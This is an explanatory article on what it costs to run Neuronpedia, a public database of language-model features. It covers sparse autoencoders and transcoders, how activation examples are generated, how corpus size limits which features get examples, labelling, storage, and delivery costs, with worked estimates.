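# What it costs to run public databases of AI model features, and who pays

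## What a hosted feature database is and where its costs arise

A hosted feature database is a public website that stores what researchers have found inside language models and lets anyone look through it. The best documented one is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created in 2023. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a public database of data from inside models and free tools that work "with no setup and no GPU". GPUs are graphics processors, the chips that language models usually run on. Decode Research, which builds and operates the site, provides them, so visitors don't need their own. The site has no advertising and, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), no way of making money and no plans for one.

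### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers and carries 2,304 numbers per token from one layer to the next. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

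Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Google PAIR, a Google research group that publishes explainers on machine learning, gives the usual explanation, which is that models often need to represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share neurons. This is called the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers, that tends to respond to one recognisable pattern in text, such as French words or mentions of monkeys.

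A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the activations $h$ at one place in the model, expands them into a much longer list $a$, and rebuilds the original from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$, while the function $\sigma$ and the training rules keep all but a few entries of $a$ at zero. Each nonzero entry is the strength of one feature's response, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The length of $a$ is the SAE's width, and widths of 16,384 and 131,072 are common on Neuronpedia.

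A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. Every layer of a model contains a block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), that processes each token's numbers separately, and a transcoder predicts the output of that block from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features at one layer also help to predict the MLP outputs of later layers. With $a_\ell$ for the features at layer $\ell$, and leaving out constant terms, the prediction for layer $\ell'$ in the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training CLTs, is

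$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, a_\ell$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. A 26-layer model therefore needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders.

An SAE usually covers one layer of a model, so researchers release SAEs in sets. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example of RES-JB, a set of 12 SAEs for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. One SAE of width 16,384 for each layer of Gemma 2 2B yields about 426,000 features in total, and researchers often add SAEs of other widths and at other locations within each layer. People cannot label that many features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, starts from this problem and uses language models to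 write the labels.

### Origin

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, the individual units inside its MLP blocks, and drew on data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team. It was also, for a while, a role-playing game with pixel art and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin came to think that the game addressed only a small part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of the SAE researcher Joseph Bloom, he closed it and turned the site over to researchers, many of whom were then moving to SAEs. In March 2024, Neuronpedia released what it calls the world's first interpretability API, which lets programs query the site. The code became open source a year later. Neurons returned in November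 2026, when the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million of them from nine models.

### One visitor's session

Neuronpedia consists of services that can each run independently, according to a copy of its code repository's README that the software index Ecosyste.ms made in April 2026. A web application serves the pages and the API. A database built on the open-source program Postgres stores features, activations, explanations and user accounts. An inference server runs a model, a labelling server writes and scores labels, and a graph server produces attribution graphs.

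When a visitor opens a dashboard, the page for one feature, the web application fetches a stored record from Postgres and displays it without running a model. Neuronpedia's page for feature 125150 at layer 17 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B carries the label "references to resources and materials related to guidance or support", which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote. Below the label are the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, led by "HERE" and "here", and the share of tokens on which the feature is active, 0.023%. To produce the page's data, somebody first had to run 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, through the model. The top tokens suggest phrases such as "click here", which the label only partly captures. The label comes from an older method. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that this method shows the labelling model the texts that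 activate a feature but not the tokens that the feature promotes. His newer method shows it both.

On Neuronpedia's page for a monkey feature in Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, visitors can click a button to generate a new label with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Searching by meaning also depends on an outside company's model. When somebody types "cat", the web application sends the word to OpenAI, which returns 256 numbers that represent its meaning. The application uses those numbers to find features whose labels have similar meanings, including ones about felines and tabbies. People who run their own copy need an OpenAI key for this search to return any results, according to the README.

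Next the visitor types a new sentence to see whether the feature responds to it. The database has no stored results for that sentence, so the web application passes it to an inference server, which keeps a model and its SAEs loaded, runs the sentence through them and returns a number for each token. This is live inference, and each model on offer needs a separate instance of the server. A single test takes so little compute that Neuronpedia does not save the result. The main expense is keeping the server available. Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* is a feature set with no such server. Visitors can browse its features, but in place of the live inference search they find a notice to contact the team and request it. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older help page, describes live tests as available for every feature, which is no longer true.

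Steering takes more computation on the same server than an activation test, which needs only one pass over the sentence. In the default method, the server adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + s\,v$ for a direction $v$ and a strength $s$. The model needs another pass through its layers for each token it writes, and according to Neuronpedia's *Steering* page, both the default model and the steered model reply. The page's sample request has a limit of 48 tokens per reply, so it can produce 96 in total. Neuronpedia caps steering at 240 requests an hour and saves the results in Postgres. A visitor who reloads or shares a steered text gets the saved copy, which saves GPU time and avoids the wait for a new one. According to the privacy policy, that wait is about ten seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy.

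Last, the visitor asks for an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows which features influenced which others and the next token. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and then traces the influences between features step by step. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, research fellows at Anthropic, wrote an open-source library for this, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The graph server loads one model and one set of transcoders at startup. For each prompt, it finds the active features, computes their effects on one another, prunes the weak ones and writes the rest to a file. In June 2025, Lin said the wait was a few seconds.

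The prompt "1 2 " produces a file of about 2 megabytes, and other files exceed 100 megabytes, so the server uploads them directly to Amazon's S3 file storage instead of passing them back through the web application. The same server can check a graph by intervening in the model. In an example from Neuronpedia's instructions for the server, Gemma 2 2B receives the French prompt "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au" and gives "basket" a 55% probability as the next token. When the server switches off a French feature and boosts a Spanish one, "baloncesto" becomes the most likely token, at 30%.

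These servers' software has changed since the April copy of the README. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) announced that one new engine now runs all of the site's production work, including activation tests, steering and circuit tracing. A model still has to be in GPU memory before the engine can do any of this work.

### Five kinds of cost

The costs behind such a session fall into five kinds, which respond differently to growth.

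| Kind of cost | More features | A larger model | More visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing once per feature set | Rises: each feature needs examples and a label | Rises: each pass over the text takes longer | No effect |
| Storage and delivery | Rises: each feature adds records | Little effect | Rises: more downloads and more saved results |
| Standing GPU cost | Rises somewhat: SAEs take up GPU memory | Rises: the weights must fit in GPU memory | No effect until the GPUs are full |
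| Cost per request | Rises for graphs and for searches across all features | Rises | Rises |
| Staff | Little effect; new methods matter more | Some effect, through setup | Some effect, through support |

According to the README, generating dashboards for an SAE takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, depending on the hardware and the size of the model. That is modest for one layer but adds up over a large release. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was still finishing dashboards and labels for some of the models in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders from Google DeepMind, and expected the work to take until mid-February. Labeling is sometimes repeated. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a post from November 2025, reports that the team relabeled many features of the original Gemma Scope after designing a better prompt for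 newer models.

Storage costs rise with the number of features, and the public data had passed five terabytes by November 2026. The cost of delivering data depends on how much is downloaded, and a single program that requests pages one after another can download far more than a person with a browser. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers whole datasets as bulk downloads, partly "to avoid hammering our server".

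A loaded model costs the same per hour regardless of how many people use it. That cost depends largely on the size of the model, but the features add to it. An SAE of width 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B consists mainly of two matrices that together contain about 75 million numbers. A server that held one SAE for each of the 26 layers would need room for roughly 2 billion numbers on top of the model's 2.6 billion (an estimate from the published dimensions). In the April 2026 design, the inference server and the graph server each load their own copy of a model, so a model that supports both kinds of request takes up memory twice. Neuronpedia's code includes a version of the graph server for Runpod Serverless, which rents out GPUs on demand and so offers a way to avoid paying for idle hours.

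Once a model is loaded, each additional request costs almost nothing until requests start to queue. Then the operator has to add GPUs, let people wait or turn some of them away. Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in a day in June 2025, a little over one per second on average, though calls that only read the database don't use a GPU. The site uses rate limits to manage heavy use and raises them for individual researchers on request, free of charge. Unlike requests to a loaded model, calls to outside companies for labels and for search by meaning each cost money.

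Staff time depends less on any of these quantities than on how fast researchers invent new things to display. Neurons, SAE features, attribution graphs and attention heads each needed new pages and new ways of storing data. Lin wrote in 2025 that collaborations with researchers "don't scale well" because his team's engineering time was the bottleneck, and gave this as a reason for open-sourcing the code. Some work stayed manual even so, and in April 2026 a researcher who had generated dashboards still had to email the team to get them into the site's public storage. Anyone can now run a private copy of Neuronpedia at their own expense. According to the README, a local copy supports only one inference server at a time, because models need so much memory and computing power that few people could run several.

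## Finding each feature's activation examples in advance

A dashboard opens without running a model because somebody has already searched a large body of text for passages that activate its feature. The search takes too long to run while a visitor waits, and it has to cover every feature in a set because nobody knows which ones visitors will open. Neuronpedia does this with SAEDashboard, a Python package from Decode Research. According to *SAEDashboard*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the package grew out of sae_vis, Callum McDougall's tool for making feature pages like those in Anthropic's research. A comment on the *SAE-vis announcement post* shows that Neuronpedia used sae_vis before SAEDashboard.

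### From a corpus to a dashboard

The operator first chooses a corpus. The README that Ecosyste.ms copied recommends the model's training dataset. Its example command for Gemma 2 2B takes 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from the Pile Uncopyrighted, a public text collection that stands in for Google's unpublished training data. Models tuned for chat need conversations instead, and Neuronpedia's dashboards for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B use two public conversation datasets. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the site offers both chat and non-chat examples, which required two searches for that feature set.

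SAEDashboard then runs the model over the corpus, 128 prompts at a time. It saves only the activations at the point where the SAE reads the model, such as the end of layer 12, in a folder called cached_activations, so that it can reuse them without rerunning the model. A cache is valid only for one model, location and corpus, and the README's instructions include deleting the old folder before each new run.

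Next, the program encodes the activations into features, 128 at a time to save memory. Each batch needs only the 128 matching rows of $W_{enc}$. At four bytes per number, the responses of 128 features on 3.1 million tokens take up 1.6 gigabytes, while those of all 16,384 features would take up 206 gigabytes, more than most GPUs hold. Almost all of these numbers are zero, but the program has to compute them all to find the ones that aren't.

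How well batching works depends on the type of SAE. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, each feature has its own threshold, so 128 features can be computed without the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ strongest responses on each token, so all the features have to be computed and compared to determine which of the 128 are active.

The program selects the passages with the strongest responses from each batch, along with a sample of weaker ones. It includes the weaker ones because a feature's strongest examples can suggest a narrower pattern than the one it responds to overall. The program also computes the dashboard's statistics, including the share of tokens that activate the feature (the density), a histogram of the feature's responses and its correlations with other features. The list of tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers depends only on the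 feature's direction and the model's output matrix, so computing it requires no text.

A separate script converts the results to Neuronpedia's format. The files then go to the site's public storage, from which any copy of Neuronpedia can import them into its database.

Cross-layer transcoders go through the same pipeline one layer per run, so a 26-layer model needs 26 runs. According to PyPI, the operator must have the transcoder's files on the local machine, including the mean and standard deviation of each layer's inputs if the transcoder uses them.

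### A worked example for Gemma 2 2B

The README's settings give $24{,}576 \times 128 = 3{,}145{,}728$ tokens, which the model processes in 192 passes of 16,384 tokens. With 2,304 numbers per token, the cache for one layer contains 7.2 billion numbers. It takes up 14.5 gigabytes in bfloat16, the two-byte format in which the command runs the model, or 29 gigabytes in float32, the four-byte format in which it runs the SAE. This is a small corpus by research standards. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses activations from layer 12 of the same model and text from the same source, but up to 500 million tokens, about 160 times as many.

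A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For 2.6 billion parameters and 3.1 million tokens, this comes to about 16,400 trillion operations. At an assumed 100 trillion operations per second, well below the peak of current data-centre chips, a GPU would finish in under three minutes. An SAE at layer 12 needs only the first half of the model, so the run could take half as long.

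The model's run is far shorter than the README's 30 minutes to a few hours, and the encoder's multiplications cannot account for the difference at ordinary widths, as these estimates show:

| | Width 16,384 | Width 131,072 | Width 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 features | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Encoder arithmetic (trillion operations) | 240 | 1,900 | 15,200 |
| Data read, if each batch rereads a 14.5 GB cache | 1.9 TB | 14.8 TB | 119 TB |
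| Time for that reading at 2 GB per second | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |

The encoder does less arithmetic than the model until its width reaches about a million, so rereading the cache is a more likely cause of the delay. If the program reads the whole cache once for every batch, and the disk supplies two gigabytes per second, reading alone takes between 15 minutes and two hours at the two common widths. That is close to the README's range, though it doesn't prove that rereading causes the delay. A machine with enough ordinary memory to hold the cache would avoid most of the wait. The program must also go through 3.1 million responses for every feature, pick out the passages and write them to files, and a fast GPU does little to speed up the writing.

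The package's developers also saw feature generation as the slow part. Their to-do list in a 2024 version of *SAEDashboard* on PyPI includes finding a way to spread it over several jobs "so we can get this all moving much faster". The work is easy to divide because each batch can run on a different machine with its own copy of the cache.

DeepMind's researchers ran into a similar limit when they trained the SAEs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gigabyte of activations per second from disk. They set up servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs. Dashboard generation could similarly handle more features each time it reads the cache. A batch of 1,024 features would cut the number of readings by a factor of eight but need 13 gigabytes for its responses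 instead of 1.6. Lower precision would also help, because bfloat16 halves the space that each number takes. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the model and the SAEs in bfloat16 made a negligible difference to how well the SAEs worked.

### From one SAE to a whole suite

Gemma Scope has SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the activations passed to the next layer. Each place has SAEs of two widths, and a few layers have more. The following totals count one SAE for each combination of layer, place and width in the list Lieberum and colleagues published.

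| Model | SAEs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 163 | 10.5 million |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 259 | 22.6 million |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 6 | 0.4 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 0.4 million |
| Total | 431 | 33.9 million |

The running time depends more on the number of features than on the number of SAEs. If a width of 16,384 takes half an hour and the time grows in proportion to the width, the suite needs about 1,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on ten GPUs. Running the models accounts for only about 50 of those hours, even if every SAE gets its own pass over the corpus. Both figures are estimates, and the total is probably low because Gemma 2 9B has wider activations, which make the cache larger.

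Decode Research planned the work on about this scale in *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, a grant proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund. The team announced 40 million dashboards with labels for Gemma Scope, and had finished about 20% of them. The whole grant was to go to computing. The team treated the job as routine, writing that it would fail only if something strange happened, such as computing suddenly costing ten times the expected price.

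Even 40 million dashboards would have left out much of the release. Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 SAEs. There are several for each combination of layer, place and width, and they differ in how many features are active at once. Covering all of them would have taken roughly 150 million dashboards, if the extra SAEs have the same mix of widths as the rest.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It has SAEs for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. The five models have 188 layers in total. With SAEs at three places in each layer, one set covering both widths has 157 million features. The release has two levels of sparsity and a separate version for each chat model, which brings the total for these SAEs to about 630 million features, not counting transcoders.

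Neuronpedia also searched more text for this release. Its dashboards for Gemma 3 4B use 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or 122 million tokens, 39 times as many as the README's command uses. Neuronpedia lists the same corpus for Gemma 3 27B. At that size, running the model is no longer a minor cost. One pass through the corpus takes about 18 GPU-hours at the assumed rate of 100 trillion operations per second, compared with three minutes in the Gemma 2 2B example.

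A separate pass for each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take almost 600 GPU-hours, even if each pass stopped at the layer it needed. Running the model once and saving the activations of every layer would avoid the repeated passes but fill about 81 terabytes. When Lieberum and colleagues trained the first Gemma Scope, they chose to save the activations, which took up about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,000 terabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

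### What a small corpus misses

The size of the corpus determines which features get good examples. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of all tokens and the corpus has $T$ tokens, the expected number of active tokens is

$$E[n] = T\,p$$

A feature that fires once per million tokens will fire about three times in the README's 3.1 million tokens. If its activations are spread evenly through the text, the chance that it never fires is roughly $e^{-Tp}$, or 4%, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the feature's firing rate. The chance is usually higher than that, because a document that mentions a rare subject tends to mention it more than once, so all three activations may come from one passage.

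| How often the feature fires | Expected in 3.1 million tokens | Expected in 122 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 315 | 12,200 |
| Once in 1 million | 3 | 122 |
| Once in 100 million | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Once in 1 billion | 0.003 | 0.12 |

Wider SAEs have more features that rarely fire. The mean firing rate of an SAE's features is the average number active on a token divided by the SAE's width. Neuronpedia hosts an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 1,048,576 features, of which 107 are active on an average token. A feature therefore fires once in about 9,800 tokens on average, and has about 320 active tokens in the README's corpus. In an SAE with 16,384 features, of which 72 are active on an average token, a feature fires once in 228 tokens on average and has almost 14,000 active tokens in the same corpus.

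The typical feature has fewer activations than the mean, because a small group of very frequent features raises the average. Lieberum and colleagues used 20 million tokens to measure firing rates for SAEs of six widths on Gemma 2 9B. They found that most features fired less often as the width increased, while a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained. McDougall and colleagues used 51 million tokens to measure firing rates on Gemma 3. Both corpora are much larger than the one in the README, although measuring firing rates doesn't require storing examples.

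This makes very wide SAEs expensive to document. If the number of features active on each token stays the same as the width $M$ grows, the mean firing rate falls as $1/M$, so the corpus must grow in proportion to $M$ to give each feature as many examples as before. The encoder must also compute $M$ responses per token. The total computation for encoding therefore grows as $M^2$, so doubling the width quadruples it.

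Rare features can be the ones researchers most want. *Domain Specific SAEs*, a post about training SAEs on narrower data, quotes an estimate from Anthropic that an SAE needs around a billion working features before it has one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The post calls finding every feature this way "extremely expensive". Documenting such a feature would also be expensive, because collecting ten examples of it would require about 10 billion tokens of general text, some 3,000 times the README's corpus. Far less text would be needed if it were about the right subject, which is a reason to select text by subject instead of only adding more.

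Some features on Neuronpedia fire rarely. One, labeled "phrases indicating the state of being unknown or unnoticed", has a density of 0.002%, or about 63 active tokens in the whole corpus. A cross-layer transcoder feature has the same density on a smaller corpus of 16,384 prompts, or about 42 active tokens. Either count is enough for a page of examples. A feature that fires once per million tokens would have a density of 0.0001%, which rounds to 0.000% on the page and looks the same as a feature that never fires.

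Prompt length also limits what the search can find. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on text with a context of up to 1,024 tokens, but the README's prompts are at most 128 tokens long. That is too short to show a feature responding to something several hundred tokens earlier, such as a speaker's return late in a long dialogue. The 512-token prompts for Gemma 3 reduce the problem and are better suited to conversations.

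Some copies of Neuronpedia's dashboards show the message "No Known Activations" where the examples should be. The cause isn't a corpus that was too small, because the same pages report that the features were active on it. One such page, for a Gemma 2 9B feature about maximums and limits, gives a density of 0.638%, or about 20,000 active tokens. Another, for a Gemma 2 2B feature about queuing, gives 0.144% of a 4.7-million-token corpus, or about 6,800 active tokens. The page for an ordinary GPT-2 Small feature gives 0.049%. Several of these features also have labels that a language model wrote from activation examples, so the examples must have existed.

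The most likely explanation is that a dashboard loads its examples separately from its statistics and displays the message until the examples arrive. A program that saves the page too early would record the message instead. This is an inference from the numbers, and Neuronpedia has not confirmed it. In any case, a density above zero means the search found the feature active somewhere.

An operator can also save money by generating examples for only some of the features. When Joseph Bloom released his SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Lin generated activation data for about the first 3,000 of the 24,576 features in each of the 12 layers, so visitors could at first look through about an eighth of them.

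### Activations from a trillion-parameter model

The largest run with published figures comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. They ran 3 billion tokens through the model and saved the activations of a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such nodes finished in about six hours. At that speed,

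$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}}{14{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 59.5 \text{ node-hours} \approx 476 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Goodfire used the activations to train an SAE, which it then used to steer the model. Filling a public database was not the purpose of the run.

Goodfire achieved this speed by adapting SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. The texts already existed, so the model could process many tokens of each text at once instead of generating them one at a time, which is much slower. The hard part was moving the activations off the GPUs without holding up the model. Goodfire's version first copies them to a spare area of GPU memory. One background process then moves them to ordinary memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a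 week.

SGLang also mixes tokens from unrelated texts in one batch and splits long texts into pieces, so the engineers had to record which text and position each set of activations came from. A dashboard needs this record to show the words around each activation.

Goodfire's speed is a check on the estimates for the Gemma models. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so processing 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs takes about 110 trillion operations per second on each GPU. That is close to the 100 trillion assumed for Gemma, although small models don't always use a GPU as fully.

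At the same speed, one node could run Kimi K2 over the README's 3.1 million tokens in less than four minutes, using half a GPU-hour. The 122 million tokens of the Gemma 3 dashboards would take about 19 GPU-hours. Anyone who can rent such a node for a few hours can therefore afford to run a trillion-parameter model over a dashboard corpus, at least for one layer. The other steps of the pipeline would remain, and at 11 kilobytes per token, the larger corpus would produce 1.3 terabytes of activations to search.

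### Labels

Labelling each feature adds to the cost, though the prompts can be short. In Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, the prompt contains the token with the strongest activation and 24 tokens of text around it. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, labelling the 40 million features in Decode Research's plan would have cost about $35,000 with Llama, $227,000 with Claude, or more than $5 million with the earlier methods. These prices are now old, but relabelling is a further expense. The queuing feature of Gemma 2 2B has three labels, from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The SAEs listed for relabelling in November 2025 in Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* contain about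 1.6 million features, or 5% of Gemma Scope.

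## Storing and delivering billions of activation examples

Neuronpedia keeps the results of these searches in two places. A live Postgres database supplies the site's pages and search results, and a bucket (a storage area) on Amazon's S3 file service holds export files that anyone can download. The two copies contain much of the same data but are priced differently.

### What the site stores for one feature

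Activation examples make up most of a feature's data. Each example stores a passage as a list of tokens and the feature's response to each token in a second list of the same length. The statistics, the labels, the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, and the list of features with the most similar directions take up much less space. Neuronpedia's page for a feature about database tables in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, for example, includes a list of similar features.

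Search by meaning also requires storing a list of 256 numbers for every label. At four bytes per number, 50 million labels need about 51 gigabytes. The OpenAI model that produces these lists returns 3,072 numbers by default, which would require 614 gigabytes. The size matters because a database searches these lists fastest when they fit in memory, which costs far more than disk space.

### The size of the collection

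The most complete figures date from March 2025, when Lin put the public datasets at more than 4 terabytes. They covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features, 50 million labels and 3 billion activation examples. Dividing these totals gives

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9 \text{ examples}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ features}} = 50 \text{ examples per feature}$$

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{3 \times 10^9 \text{ examples}} \approx 1.3 \text{ kB per example}, \qquad \frac{4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ features}} \approx 67 \text{ kB per feature}$$

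These are estimates from rounded totals, and the size per example is slightly too high because the 4 terabytes also include labels and statistics. Still, 1.3 kilobytes is about the size of a 128-token passage stored as plain text with its responses. Each token takes about eight bytes with its quotation marks and comma, and its response, which is nearly always zero, takes two more, for a total of about 1,280 bytes.

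The passages also repeat. An SAE of width 16,384 with 50 examples per feature has about 819,000 examples, but the README's corpus has only 24,576 prompts, so each prompt appears an average of 33 times in that SAE's data. At a width of 131,072, the average is 267. The copies waste space, but they let the web application build a page without looking up each passage elsewhere.

The 4 terabytes is the size of the exports, not the live database. Decode's donation page on the fundraising site Every.org also gives "4TB+" as the size of the public datasets. The live database may differ in size because it also holds user accounts, visitors' lists and saved steering results, and because Postgres stores data differently. Postgres adds a header to every row and builds indexes, which speed up searches but take up space. It can also store numbers more compactly than text does.

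Data can take up more or less space in a Postgres database than in the file it was loaded from. *Postgres sample data*, a page from the database hosting company Neon, lists the sizes of several datasets before and after installation. A 1.2-gigabyte file of airline data grew to 6.7 gigabytes, while a 1.7-gigabyte file of text embeddings, lists of numbers like those used for search by meaning, shrank to 850 megabytes. If Neuronpedia's data fell between these two cases, 5 terabytes of exports would take up between 2.5 and 28 terabytes in a database.

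*Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) reported more than 600,000 dashboards and listed "producing and storing feature dashboards" as a challenge. At 67 kilobytes each, those dashboards would have taken up 40 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop. A year later, Neuronpedia had a hundred times as many features.

By late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models and put the size of its data at more than five terabytes, which is probably well below the true size. Neuronpedia had announced more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 in January, spread over ten versions of Gemma 3, and added 8.6 million neurons in November. At the 2025 average storage per feature, the Gemma 3 features would take up 4.3 terabytes and the neurons about 0.6 terabytes. With the original 4 terabytes, that makes 8.9 terabytes before counting any other release.

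The gap may exist because the newer features have fewer examples or because the exports do not include all of them yet. The home page's figures may also be out of date, since it describes a search over 50 million features, fewer than the site had in March 2025. Longer passages would widen the gap. The Gemma 3 dashboards use prompts of 512 tokens, so storing each prompt whole would take about four times as much space per example.

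### What storage and delivery cost

*Amazon Web Services pricing*, a comparison page with list prices from June 2026, gives $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard S3 storage and $0.09 per gigabyte for data sent out to the internet. It lists the smallest managed Postgres database (one that Amazon installs, backs up and repairs) at $15 a month with 20 gigabytes of disk.

That entry-level price is a poor guide to the cost of a database of several terabytes, so the estimate below assumes $0.115 per gigabyte for disk and $650 a month for a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the label embeddings. It also assumes 5 terabytes as the size of both copies and ignores discounts and free allowances.

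| Item | Basis | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Export files in S3 | 5 TB | $115 a month |
| Database disk | 5 TB | $575 a month |
| Database machine | 64 GB of memory | $650 a month |
| Traffic from dashboards | 100,000 a day at 67 kB each | $18 a month |
| Traffic from the exports | One complete download | $450 each time |

On these assumptions, the database costs over ten times as much as the export files. The disk alone would cost from about $290 a month for 2.5 terabytes to about $3,200 for 28 terabytes. A second machine that can take over if the first one fails would roughly double the database's cost.

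Ordinary visitors add very little to the cost. Dashboard traffic would cost less than an estimated $20 a month even if every day were as busy as the site's record day in June 2025 and every API call delivered a full page of examples. A complete bulk download, by contrast, costs as much as storing the exports for almost four months, and three in a month would cost about $1,300, slightly more than the database.

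Few people need all the data. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on training a model to explain features, used labels and examples from the bulk exports for selected SAEs. It filtered out invalid records and duplicate passages, and kept at most 12 examples per feature. At the average size, a download of one SAE of width 16,384 is about 1.1 gigabytes and costs the site ten cents.

The cost of a download also depends on where the downloader is. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, transferring data from S3 to one of its rented servers in the same region is free. Neuronpedia's bucket is in the us-east-1 region, in Virginia, according to its address. A researcher who rents a server there can read the entire export without adding to Neuronpedia's traffic bill, but must pay for the server. Transfers from S3 to CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering files from locations near their readers,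 are also free, but CloudFront charges to send the files on.

Bulk exports also spare the database millions of separate requests. Before the exports covered everything, staff filled the gaps by hand. According to an undated Neuronpedia help page, the collection was smaller and the team was gradually extending it. Researchers could email for anything missing, and the team could usually supply it within 48 hours.

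### Static files or a searchable database

A feature website can also work without a database if the operator generates every page in advance and puts the files on a server, which sends them out unchanged. Neel Nanda made Neuroscope this way in 2022. It shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of models. OpenAI's Neuron viewer, which displays records prepared in advance, also shows examples from weaker ranges of activation, explanations by GPT-4 and lists of related neurons.

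Storing Neuronpedia's dashboards as 5 terabytes of static files would cost $115 a month. Three million page requests would add about $1, at Amazon's rate of $0.0004 per thousand, and the traffic would still cost $18. The total would be about $134 a month, compared with more than $1,200 for the database (both are estimates). Uploading 60 million separate files would cost $300, because Amazon charges $0.005 per thousand uploads.

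With static files alone, visitors can open a feature whose number they know, but they can't search 50 million labels for one about cats. They also can't comment, save lists or add labels, because these require a program that stores new data. To change an item on every page, the operator has to generate and upload all the files again. With a database, the operator changes the page's code once, and every page shows its existing records in the new design.

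A visitor's browser can search a small collection. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* presents saved replies to the question "Who are you?" from Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, with one or two of its neurons turned up or down. Visitors can search and sort the replies, and the full data is a single downloadable file. The larger search behind the collection tried 5,984 neuron directions, counting up and down separately, or about half a percent of the possible ones. Sending 50 million labels to a browser would be impractical, because at 50 bytes each they would make a 2.5-gigabyte file.

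*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) takes another approach to keeping a static site small. It has pages for only a few neurons from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public, since nobody could look at every neuron. GitHub hosts the pages. A separate public dataset covers all the model's neurons, and anyone can use the published code to generate another page and submit it to the site.

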